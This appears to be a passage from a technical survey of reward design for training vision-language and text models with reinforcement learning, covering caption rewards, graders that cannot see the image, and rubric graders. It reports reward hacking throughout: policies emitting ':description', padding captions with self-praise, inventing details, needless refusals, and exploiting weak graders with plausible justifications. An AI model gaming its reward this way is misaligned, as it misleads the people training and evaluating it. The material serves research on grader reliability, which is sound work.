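Shuffling matters because language models favour certain option positions. With one draw per caption, the trained policy averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 48.4 for four draws and 48.3 for eight. Some of the improvement probably comes from averaging over draws, which makes the reward less noisy. If a caption leads to the right answer 62.5% of the time, its reward has a standard deviation of 0.48 with one draw and 0.17 with eight.

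A 72-billion-parameter vision-language model wrote five questions for each photograph, chart or document. Many such questions, like one about the colour of a banana, can be answered without the image, so they would reward a caption even if it left out the relevant detail. Xing and colleagues therefore had a smaller vision-language model try each question four times. They kept a question only if the model usually answered it correctly with the image and usually failed without it. About 75,000 images had questions that passed. Training on rejected questions instead lowered the average score by 1.1 points. The filter was strict, so many of the rejected questions gave little hint of their answers.

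Suppose a photograph shows a market stall, and the four questions ask for the colour of the awning, the number of crates, the word on the sign, and the object leaning against the stall. Each question has four options, so a reader who finds nothing relevant in the caption guesses correctly a quarter of the time. The table shows the chance of answering each question correctly and the resulting average reward and advantage.

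| Caption | Awning | Crates | Sign | Object | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets all four details right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.99 |
| Mentions only the awning and the crates | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | −0.84 |
| Gets the awning and sign right, miscounts the crates, omits the object | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | −1.15 |
| Gets all four right and adds a dog that isn't there | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.99 |

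The miscount earns less reward than leaving out the number would have, provided the wrong number is among the options. This discourages some errors. However, stating a detail that has a probability p of being right earns p on average on that question, while leaving it out earns 0.25, so the reward favours stating anything that is more than 25% likely to be true. The invented dog does not lower the reward, because no question covers it.

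Xing and colleagues tested the captions on eleven benchmarks, again by having a text-only model answer questions from them. The policy's average score rose from 39.9 to 48.3, matching a 72-billion-parameter model in the same family. This test closely resembles the reward, and the model answering the questions is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training, so the policy may partly have learned to write captions that suit that particular model.

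Training other models on the captions is a more independent test. Xing and colleagues had the trained policy rewrite the captions in two existing image-caption collections. Across twelve benchmarks, models trained on the new captions averaged 58.7 instead of 56.7 for one collection, and 59.9 instead of 57.1 for the other.

Training needed few questions per image. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it to 48.5. This is probably because the policy never sees the questions, so it has to describe anything that might be asked about.

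### What image-reading graders rewarded instead

Xing and colleagues also trained the same policy with two image-reading graders that rated the quality of its captions. With UnifiedReward, a model trained to score images and text, the captions got shorter until the policy wrote only ":description". The policy's average score ended at 38.4, lower than before training. The researchers attribute the shortening to UnifiedReward's training data, which included many short captions that name only the main objects.

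When Qwen2.5-VL-3B was the grader, the captions grew longer instead. The policy padded them with material unrelated to the image and with repeated claims that the caption was of high quality. The average still rose to 42.5, well below the 48.3 reached with questions.

Xing and colleagues conclude that ratings from vision-language models are fundamentally unreliable as rewards. Their runs don't support so general a claim, since both graders were small. The runs also don't show that access to the image caused the problem. Huang and colleagues' policy learned to praise its own responses even though its graders read only text. The common weakness seems to be asking a model for an overall rating, which CapRL avoids by asking for answers that can be checked against a key.

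### False details and stuffed captions

Like CapRL's questions, the perception reward in *Perception-R1* measures only how much of a prepared list the response covers. A response that reflects every listed fact gets the full perception reward even if it also describes a line that isn't in the diagram. The answer check may catch this error if the policy's reasoning depends on it, but captions have no final answer to check.

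Later tests suggest that training improves a policy's thoroughness faster than its accuracy. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and ran further tests of the image captions. On one of these tests, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7, while factual accuracy rose only from 79.3 to 80.5. On video, accuracy fell. The table compares Qwen3-VL-4B before and after training. Recall is the share of the reference description that the caption covers, and precision is the share of the caption's statements that a language model accepted as correct.

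| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to small errors and invented details in longer captions, and partly to correct details that are missing from the references. The scores can't distinguish between these causes. But the reward encourages the policy to include doubtful details, so at least some of the drop probably comes from real errors.

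Grading a caption by the questions it answers also gives the policy a reason to write more, since every added fact might answer a question. Without a limit on length, more than 30% of the video captions grew so long that the system cut them off. CapRL++ therefore adds a length reward, which is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. Caption length then stabilized, and scores on video benchmarks were similar. A policy can still earn the full length reward with a list of disconnected facts.

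*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested the released CapRL model and found that its captions were about three times as long as those of the model it was trained from. The score had risen from 70.0 to 82.6 on CaptionQA, which measures how well captions support question answering, but had fallen from −34.0 to −50.6 on CapArena, which compares captions in pairs for overall quality.

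Ye and colleagues address this by dropping the text-only restriction. A language model splits the caption into single claims, and an image-reading model checks each one. A claim passes only if it is true and refers to something a person could point to in the image. The precision reward is the share of claims that pass, so the caption with the invented dog would score four out of five instead of full marks. Two other rewards measure language quality and the share of a reference caption's claims that the policy's caption includes.

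This produced more balanced captions, with scores of 75.0 on CaptionQA and −3.8 on CapArena, but it kept less than half of CapRL's gain in usefulness. In separate runs with equal weights, removing the precision reward lowered the score on a test of correctness and completeness from 52.0 to 41.2, below the untrained policy's 43.3.

Checking claims against the image also created new ways to exploit the reward. When Ye and colleagues kept the image check but dropped the requirement that claims describe something one can point to in the image, the same score fell to 39.2. The policy filled its captions with remarks about mood and composition, such as the balance and harmony of three stone blocks. A policy can also avoid false claims by making very few. To prevent this, they set the language reward to zero if a caption was less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. With only an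 upper limit, captions shrank to well below their original length.

### Wrong annotations

An error in the supplied text affects every response to the prompt. Xiao and colleagues checked 100 of their problems by hand and found mistakes about the diagram in four. Keeping only solutions with the right answer can't remove all such mistakes, because a solution can contain one and still reach the right answer, just as the policy sometimes reaches the right answer by luck.

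The researchers tested the effect of grader errors by reversing a random share of the grader's verdicts on individual facts. The average score fell from 53.0 to 51.9 with 10% reversed and to 51.5 with 20%. The policy scored 51.7 when trained with the repetition penalty but no written facts, so by that comparison reversing 20% of the verdicts removed the whole benefit of the facts, although differences of a few tenths of a point between training runs mean little. The researchers describe the method as robust because both scores with reversed verdicts exceed the 50.6 of ordinary training.

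Random reversals are also milder than real annotation errors. Suppose the list gives GE as 12 when the diagram shows 10. Every response that correctly gives 10 loses credit for that fact, and every response that gives 12 gains it. The policy went through the problems 25 times, so the same mistake would recur on each pass. The answer reward counteracts this if the wrong length leads to a wrong answer.

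A wrong answer key would do similar damage in CapRL. The filter offers some protection because a second model looks at the image and its answer has to match the key. However, the models that write and filter the questions belong to the same family and may misread an image in the same way.

### Captions for safety decisions

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, use a caption-reading model to make policies safer. A harmful request can be hidden in an image, for instance when the user asks how to buy "the object in the first image" and the image shows a pistol. In SafeCap, the policy writes a caption and then its answer. A text-only model, Qwen3-4B, reads the caption and the question and writes an answer of its own. The caption reward is

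R_cap = g · u

where g is 1 if the two answers agree on whether the situation is safe and 0 if they don't, and u is a grade from 0 to 5 for the amount of concrete detail in the caption.

The grader that sets u doesn't see the image and is instructed not to judge whether the caption is correct, so invented details can raise the grade. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If the caption omits the pistol, both models may treat the request as harmless, and g is still 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can't by itself identify factual errors in a caption. They monitored responses during training and saw no systematic invention, but give no figures.

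The policy gets a separate reward for its final answer. This reward is the answer's usefulness grade, from 0 to 5, multiplied by 0.35 for each point of harm on a five-point scale. An answer graded 4 for usefulness gets a reward of 4 if it is harmless and 1.4 if it has one point of harm.

Training raised the average safety score of a four-billion-parameter policy from 40.4 to 59.4 and left its average on vision benchmarks almost unchanged. Most of the evidence suggests that the final-answer reward was the main cause of the safety gain. Removing it lowered safety by 6.5 points, while removing the caption reward lowered safety by 2.5 points and vision scores by 2.4. When the text-only model Qwen3-4B answered from the policy's captions alone, its safety score fell from 42.8 with captions written before training to 39.6 with captions written after it. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 44.3 with the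 same captions, so the result depends heavily on which model reads them.

### Video and sound

A caption of a video also has to record when things happen. For about 20,000 videos, mostly clips under 30 seconds, Yang and colleagues added questions about timing, such as when a man first opens a blue door. They also added a format reward for timestamps. Half of it is the share of timestamps that are valid (an event can't end before it starts, for example), and the other half depends on whether they are in chronological order. A caption that gives the wrong second for the door opening can still earn the full format reward, so only the timing questions test whether timestamps are accurate.

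With captions from the trained policy, a text-only model's score at locating events rose from 10.4 to 21.4. The average across all the video tests rose from 41.2 to 47.5, compared with 44.7 for a policy trained with a vision-language model as the grader. A four-billion-parameter model trained on the policy's captions averaged 45.9 on eight video benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for one trained on GPT-4o's captions of the same videos. Most of that difference came from three benchmarks on locating events, where explicit timestamps help most.

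CapRL++ describes what a video shows and doesn't use its sound, but neither design requires the evidence to be visual. For a recording of speech, the obvious substitute is a transcript, which is enough to check what a speaker said but not how they said it. "Fine, do what you like" can be cheerful or bitter, and a grader with only the transcript would have to guess the tone from the wording. Training on its verdicts would teach the policy to guess the same way instead of using the audio.

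A list of facts for such a recording would need entries for tone, pauses and changes of speaker, written by a person or model that had heard it. CapRL's filter, which drops questions that a model can answer with no input, would instead have to drop those that a model can answer from the transcript. The remaining questions would test whether the policy's description conveys information that is only in the sound.

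## Claims that a text-only grader cannot check

A transcript, a list of facts or a set of questions covers only part of an image or recording, and a response can make claims about the rest. A grounded claim is one that the image, recording or other input supports. "The car is red" is grounded if the photograph shows a red car, but not if the car is blue or there is no car.

### Two photographs, one grade

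Suppose two photographs show the same street, with a red car in one and a blue car in the other. A user asks what colour the car is in each photograph, and the policy answers "The car is red" both times. A grader that has neither the photographs nor a description of them receives the same text twice. Its verdicts can differ only through random sampling, so the true answer and the false one get the same reward on average. A more capable grader would do no better, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two cases.

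The grader's average reward is g(q, a), where q is the question and a is the response. The intended quality, f(v, q, a), also depends on the image v. For a given question, the response with the highest g is the same for every image, so a policy rewarded only by g gains nothing from using the image. If the grader also receives a description d(v), the reward becomes g(q, a, d(v)) and can vary with the image, but only through the details included in the description.

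This does harm mainly because graders score plausible colours higher. If a grader scored every colour equally, the scores would give no advantage in GRPO. Suppose a photograph shows a green banana, and two of four responses call it green while two call it yellow. Correct scores of 1 for "green" and 0 for "yellow" give advantages of +1 and −1. A grader without the photograph might give 0.9 to "yellow" and 0.3 to "green", because bananas are usually yellow. The advantages then reverse, and the update trains the policy to contradict the photograph. Even a lead of 0.52 to 0.50 for "yellow" would have the same effect.

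A text-only grader can check some claims about an image without seeing it. It can catch a caption that puts the car on the left in one sentence and on the right in the next. It can also catch a wrong sum of two figures read from a chart, but it can't tell whether the policy read those figures correctly.

### Rewards that ignore the image

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with rule-based rewards that did not use the image, then used a strong image-reading model to judge the results. Like text-only language-model graders, these rules score a response from its text and some stored notes, so the findings apply to such graders by analogy.

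Most of the experiments used safety questions about images, where the policy should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning them on example answers, Yao and colleagues trained them with GRPO on 649 prompts and compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward looks for a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", and compares the result with a label that marks the request as harmless or risky.
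- The answer-aware reward also counts how many words of a reference answer appear in the response.
- The evidence-aware reward also gives credit for words from a list of things visible in the image, and subtracts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

The outcome-only reward gives +3 for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it gives −1.5 for refusing and +1.5 for answering, whether or not the answer is right. If a policy assigns probability r to a request being risky, its expected reward is 4.5r − 1.5 for refusing and 1.5 − 4.5r for answering, so refusing is better whenever r is above one third. The reward also drops by 0.01 per word, which favours short refusals. If an answer would take 100 more words than a refusal, the threshold falls to 22%. Since 36% of the training prompts are risky, a policy that ignored both the image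 and the question would do best by refusing everything.

The judge, a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family, received the image, the risk label and the reference answer. It marked a response as hacking if, for example, the response refused needlessly or gave a generic answer that ignored the image. The table shows the share of responses to 320 test prompts that the judge marked as hacking.

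| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, by keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked the reward less, but the outcome-only reward still made the 32-billion-parameter policy worse on average. On the judge's 0-to-10 scale, the policy scored below its fine-tuned starting point on 54.9% of prompts, and its average score fell by 0.64. With the answer-aware reward, the average rose by 0.22, although 26.4% of responses still got worse.

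Checking for visual evidence by keyword led to more hacking than the answer-aware reward did. A response earns the evidence credit by naming listed objects, whatever it claims about them, so "The man hands the child a knife" and "The child hands the man a knife" earn the same credit. The four differences in hacking are small, between 7 and 11 responses out of 320, and none is convincing alone, but all are in the same direction. When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous requests, the difference for the smallest policy grew to 6.1 percentage points (36.7% against 30.6%).

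A hacking rate doesn't show how many faults came from reinforcement learning, since the policy may have inherited some of them. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured the rate among prompts where the reward ranked the trained policy's response above the fine-tuned model's. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall one, so the reward's gains fell disproportionately on bad responses. Yao and colleagues take this as confirmation that training creates new failures, but the measure doesn't account for whether the fine-tuned model's response had the same fault. The falling scores in the direct comparison are better evidence of new damage.

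A milder version of the problem occurred with questions about charts. During training, a reward based only on correct formatting rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

Yao and colleagues also tested an image-reading grader on the charts, which judged whether a response's main claims were visible in the chart. When they added its verdict to the answer-aware reward, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. However, they tested the keyword check on safety questions and the image-reading grader on charts, so the difference in tasks could explain the different results. The model used as the image-reading grader also judged the final responses, and the policy may have learned to suit it.

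A text-only language-model grader would fall between these two checkers. It could distinguish who hands the knife to whom, so a bare list of nouns would fool it less easily. It still couldn't check whether the photograph shows a knife unless its notes mention one.

### Training with grey images

Even when the check on its answers is exact, a policy can earn reward without learning to use the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026; not the *BalCapRL* team) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems for 100 steps, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. During training, one version of the policy saw the real diagrams, while the others saw a caption, no image or a plain grey rectangle. Every version then took the same test with real diagrams, on which the untrained model scored 17.5%.

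| Input during training, besides the question | Gain on the test | Share of the real-diagram gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 points | 100% |
| Caption of the diagram | 17.1 points | 72% |
| No image | 13.7 points | 57% |
| Grey rectangle | 12.5 points | 52% |

Training a 7-billion-parameter policy with grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain. Better formatting does not explain this, because training with grey rectangles still produced 51% of the gain on questions where the untrained 3-billion-parameter model had already given a readable answer. The policies did use the diagrams during the test, since no version gained more than five points without them. So an improvement can depend on having the image at test time even if training on images did not produce it.

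Longer training on real diagrams even made one visual skill worse. In two runs of 400 steps, geometry scores rose to 43.6% and 45.3%, while scores for finding a named point in a plot and reading its position fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. The plots in the second test come in pairs with the same question but different answers, and the policy gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A policy that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and scores zero, for the same reason that a text-only grader can't tell the two photographs of the car apart.

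Ye and colleagues then built a task that a policy could hardly solve without seeing the images. Each training image is a plot with 8 or 12 labelled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. Without the plots, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered 0.3% of the training questions correctly. Training with the plots raised its accuracy on new 20-point plots from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Training with grey rectangles in place of the plots brought essentially no improvement by step 30, and across four repetitions accuracy was an average of 35.4 percentage points higher with the real plots.

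Another version of the experiment kept the real plots but added captions from which the policy could work out the answers. The policy earned almost full marks for correctness during training, but when tested with the plots alone, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 when trained without captions. The reward was the same, but the captions let the policy earn it without searching the plots.

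These experiments changed the policy's input rather than a grader's. A developer who uses a text-only grader could still apply the same control by training a second policy on grey images. If its reward rises almost as much as that of the policy trained on real images, the grader is mostly rewarding something other than the use of visual information.

Mixing ordinary image questions into the training set is also a partial remedy. Training on one third plots of this kind and two thirds ordinary questions produced a gain of 27.5 points on the 20-point plots, compared with 33.0 for training on plots alone. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 51.9% after mixed training and 41.9% after training on plots alone, compared with 50.9% for the untrained model.

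### Showing the grader the image

Giving the grader the image as well may not solve the problem. In Yu and colleagues' audit, it slightly increased undeserved credit, though the difference may be due to chance. Other audits suggest that graders often give the image too little weight.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, six models judged which of two answers to a question about an image was better. When the image was removed, their agreement with people fell by less than 3 points on one benchmark and less than 5 on another. The models relied heavily on how much detail an answer contained. GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of cases where people preferred the more detailed answer, but in only 26.3% of cases where they preferred the less detailed one. In some of these cases, it answered the question correctly when asked directly but, as a judge, chose the answer that contradicted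 its own.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how much an explanation sways graders that have the image. Their benchmark, JUPE, contains 250 questions about medical images, charts and scenes that tend to make models invent details. For the 180 questions in the main set, a model wrote 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers. Fourteen graders judged each answer without a reference answer, first on its own and then with different kinds of supporting text. These included plain justifications (short arguments written after the answer), reasoning traces (the steps written together with the answer) and persuasive arguments, which used 41 techniques, including threats.

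| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 points, and a reasoning trace lowered it by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective. Even when a grader had called an answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept that answer 36% to 39% of the time.

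The graders also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations may have made them more lenient rather than worse at telling right from wrong. Cai and colleagues separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which models a yes/no judgement as an impression compared with a threshold. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and C the share of correct answers rejected, then

d′ = z(W) − z(C)

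c = ½ [z(W) + z(C)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the grader separates right from wrong better, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain justification moves c from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ goes from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both numbers for each grader and found the same pattern, a clear shift in the threshold and no clear change in d′. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so an audit that reports only accuracy would miss the effect.

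The audit used fixed answers and did not train a policy on the verdicts, but the results in the table suggest what training would reward. When answers had no explanation, the graders accepted 76.7% of correct ones and 57.6% of wrong ones, a difference of 19 points. Adding a plain justification to a wrong answer raised its chance of acceptance by 13 points. If only some responses to a prompt include a justification, a policy can gain about two thirds as much from adding one as from being right, and adding one is probably easier to learn.

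Once every response contains an equally convincing argument, the lower threshold favours none of them. The grader then accepts correct answers 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This gap equals the factor J from the first section, so such verdicts would carry only about 17% of a perfect grader's learning signal.

Two controls show that the graders responded to the content of the explanations. When the added text had the form of an explanation but no specific content, the graders became slightly stricter. When it was a reasoning trace for a different question in the same field, all 14 graders became stricter, and their rejection rate for correct answers rose by 30.7 percentage points. Graders therefore give undeserved credit only when the text supports the particular answer, as a policy's own reasoning normally does.

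Two of the 14 graders were exceptions. With a plain justification, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 67.7% of wrong answers, up from 61.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 38.5%, up from 28.1%. Gemini's verdicts depended little on what the justification said, while Luna used its content to better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On a second set of questions, about objects in photographs, the justifications misled Luna too. The eight open models, which developers can run cheaply enough for training, lost 20 points on average.

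Difficulty reading the images explains only part of this. On 70 easy questions, which the graders answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly, persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. The image did help, since replacing it with a blank one usually made a grader worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But visual aids can also mislead. On the questions about objects in photographs, the graders rejected 57.5% of wrong answers that came with a plain justification, but only 50.3% when a red box also accurately marked the incorrect object that the answer named.

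Explanations also had a larger effect when the researchers merged each answer and its explanation into one free-form response, which is closer to what a policy writes in training. They raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test.

Telling a grader to judge conservatively helps some models. It raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* proposes a more elaborate procedure called BIRCH. The grader first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into one text, then compares the original answers with that text. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and from 26.3% to 45.3% where people preferred the less detailed answer. BIRCH replaces the image with text, as a list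 of written facts does, but its text covers the claims that the answers make. Grading took about twice as long in a test with one model, and a grader that misreads the image will write its mistake into the text.

### Using the image only to write the criteria

A developer can also have a strong model process each image once, before training, and write the relevant visual facts into the rubric. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, gave Gemini-3-Pro the image, question and reference answer for 50,248 examples. It produced about seven criteria per example, and 59% of them concern what the image shows. The grader during training, Qwen3-VL-235B, can process images but received only the response and one criterion at a time. Because it graded from text alone, each criterion about the image had to state the visual fact, for example that revenue rose by 80% in February.

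Half of the reward comes from the final answer and half from the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Some criteria describe a likely mistake, and a response that makes it loses both halves. The policy, an eight-billion-parameter model, wrote 12 responses to each prompt.

Tian and colleagues also tried to direct the credit to the right part of a response instead of spreading it evenly. The grader quotes the sentence on which it based its verdict, and the criterion affects only the text up to the end of that sentence. The advantage of the token at position t is

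A_t = 0.5 · z(answer) + 0.5 · Σ_j ρ_j · z(s_j) · M_j,t

where z is the usual GRPO comparison within the group, applied to one score at a time. The verdict on criterion j is s_j, and ρ_j is that criterion's share of the total weight. M_j,t is 1 up to the end of the quoted sentence and 0 after it. If the training program can't find the sentence, the criterion affects the whole response.

Suppose a response reads a chart correctly in its second sentence and draws a false conclusion in its fifth. Credit for the reading stops after the second sentence, so the false conclusion gets none of it. But blame for the conclusion also applies to everything before it, including the correct reading. Because responses are compared separately on each criterion, if the grader wrongly credits one of 12 responses with meeting a criterion that none of them meets, that response gets an advantage of +3.32 before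 weighting.

On four measures of general and academic image questions, the policy averaged 66.25 when trained on answers alone, 67.74 with the rubric added as a single score, and 68.04 with the directed credit. On seven measures of visual mathematics, charts and logic, the average rose only from 61.94 to 62.45, and one mathematics score fell from 52.2 to 49.4. The training runs with and without the rubric used different batch sizes, which could account for part of these small differences.

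These benchmarks all score answers without counting unsupported claims, so the results don't show whether the policy's descriptions became more faithful to the images, which was the purpose of the method. Tian and colleagues also warn that mistakes in the criteria can pass directly into the reward, as mistakes in a list of written facts do.

### An input that no grader can read

For some inputs, nobody can write such criteria. An activation is a long list of numbers that a language model computes while processing a text, and people can't read its meaning directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in words and a second to rebuild each activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward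 for the description. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains that the descriptions can't be checked for accuracy directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. After a first round of training on text summaries, the rebuilt activations captured 30–40% of the variation in the originals, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. The descriptions also contain claims about the text the model was processing, which a reader can check, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to verify individual claims. Many false claims fit the theme of the text, such as naming a particular king when the passage mentions only his dynasty, and these helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did.

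## Undeserved credit and missing criteria

A response with bad content can score too high even when the grader has all the text it needs. Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn at home, and one criterion requires the response to recommend cool running water for at least ten minutes. The policy recommends cool water without giving a duration, then wrongly adds that butter will soothe the skin. If the grader marks the criterion as met, it gives undeserved credit. If no criterion covers harmful home remedies, the response also loses no points for recommending butter.

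A better grader would detect the missing ten minutes. But the rubric has no criterion about the butter, so the sum of the verdicts would overrate the response even if every verdict were correct. To fix that, a developer has to change the rubric's criteria or how the program combines the verdicts.

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured both faults in the same training runs. They identified undeserved credit by comparing the training grader with stronger models that applied the same rubric. They looked for missing criteria by comparing the stronger models' preferences with and without the rubric. The policies and graders all worked from text, so a missing image can't explain any of the errors.

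### Error rates on single criteria

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 18 models judge whether an output meets a criterion, using 2,458 output-criterion pairs labelled by people. The outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents' work, averaging 49,400. Models are scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria they recognise as met and the share of unmet criteria they recognise as unmet, so guessing scores 50.

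The best model scored 94.7 on the reports and 89.4 on the coding records, close to the human annotators' 94.5 and 90.5. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scored 88.9 and 77.1. The factor J from the first section is twice the balanced accuracy, expressed as a fraction, minus one. If GPT-OSS-120B's errors followed no pattern, its verdicts would provide about 78% of a perfect grader's learning signal on reports and 54% on coding records.

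In one case from Peng and colleagues, an assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys, and the criterion is that it must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant correctly refused to paste a key but gave the hidden rule as its reason. The grader wrongly marked the criterion as met because the refusal was right. Peng and colleagues left out criteria that combine several conditions, which are a common source of undeserved credit, so their scores probably overstate the graders' accuracy.

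Mahmoud and colleagues chose their training graders with a similar audit. The untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The researchers compared each candidate grader's verdicts on these answers with the majority vote of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows undeserved and missed credit as shares of all verdicts. The remaining verdicts agreed with the panel.

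| Grader | Undeserved credit, medicine | Undeserved credit, science | Missed credit, medicine | Missed credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

All five gave undeserved credit more often than they missed credit, and the gap was widest for the least accurate grader.

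Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct. In *Rubricon* (2026), eight repeated runs of GPT-5 mini agreed on 97.2% of criteria, but in the audit above, GPT-5 mini disagreed with the panel on about 9%. The two studies used different data, but if both figures held for the same responses, most of the model's errors would recur every time it graded them, which would make them bias rather than noise.

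### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained the policy on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with language-model-generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The strong grader costs substantially more to run. All other training settings were the same.

Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 held-out prompts, and both the training grader and the panel judged its answers. The researchers looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. They counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel models rejected it. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited weight that is incorrect:

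exploitation rate = Σ w · N · U / Σ w · N

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and U is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. For the question about the burn, the verdicts at two successive checkpoints might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel models accepting it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cool water | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | Not new |
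| Gives a duration of at least ten minutes | 4 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 | New, incorrect |
| Warns against ice | 3 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | New, correct |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 | New, not counted as incorrect |
| Recommends a clean dressing | 2 | No | No | 0 of 3 | Not credited |

The newly credited weight is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, of which 4 is incorrect, so the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it requires all three rejections; if two were enough, the rate would be 70%.

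With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader and larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

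The rate can also rise because the grader changes its verdicts at random, which is less worrying. Random changes add incorrect new credits at every checkpoint, and these make up a larger share of all new credits once the policy has few real improvements left to make. But they wouldn't explain why the weak grader's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had fallen to 0.36 by step 450.

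Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak grader therefore improved the policy, but training for too long undid about a fifth of the gain.

The panel is a stronger reference, but it can still be wrong. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally, against about 3,200 verdicts per field by medical and science experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, at 80.2 and 80.1, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the strong grader's "incorrect" credits may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

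The opposite error can also happen, because the panel can't reveal a mistake it shares with the training grader. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one model made 83 confident errors on items that all three language-model graders had also scored. The graders' median verdict repeated the model's wrong answer every time.

### What the graders credited by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training grader had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The table illustrates each category with an invented response.

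| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Response that gets credit anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends cool running water for at least ten minutes | Recommends cool running water |
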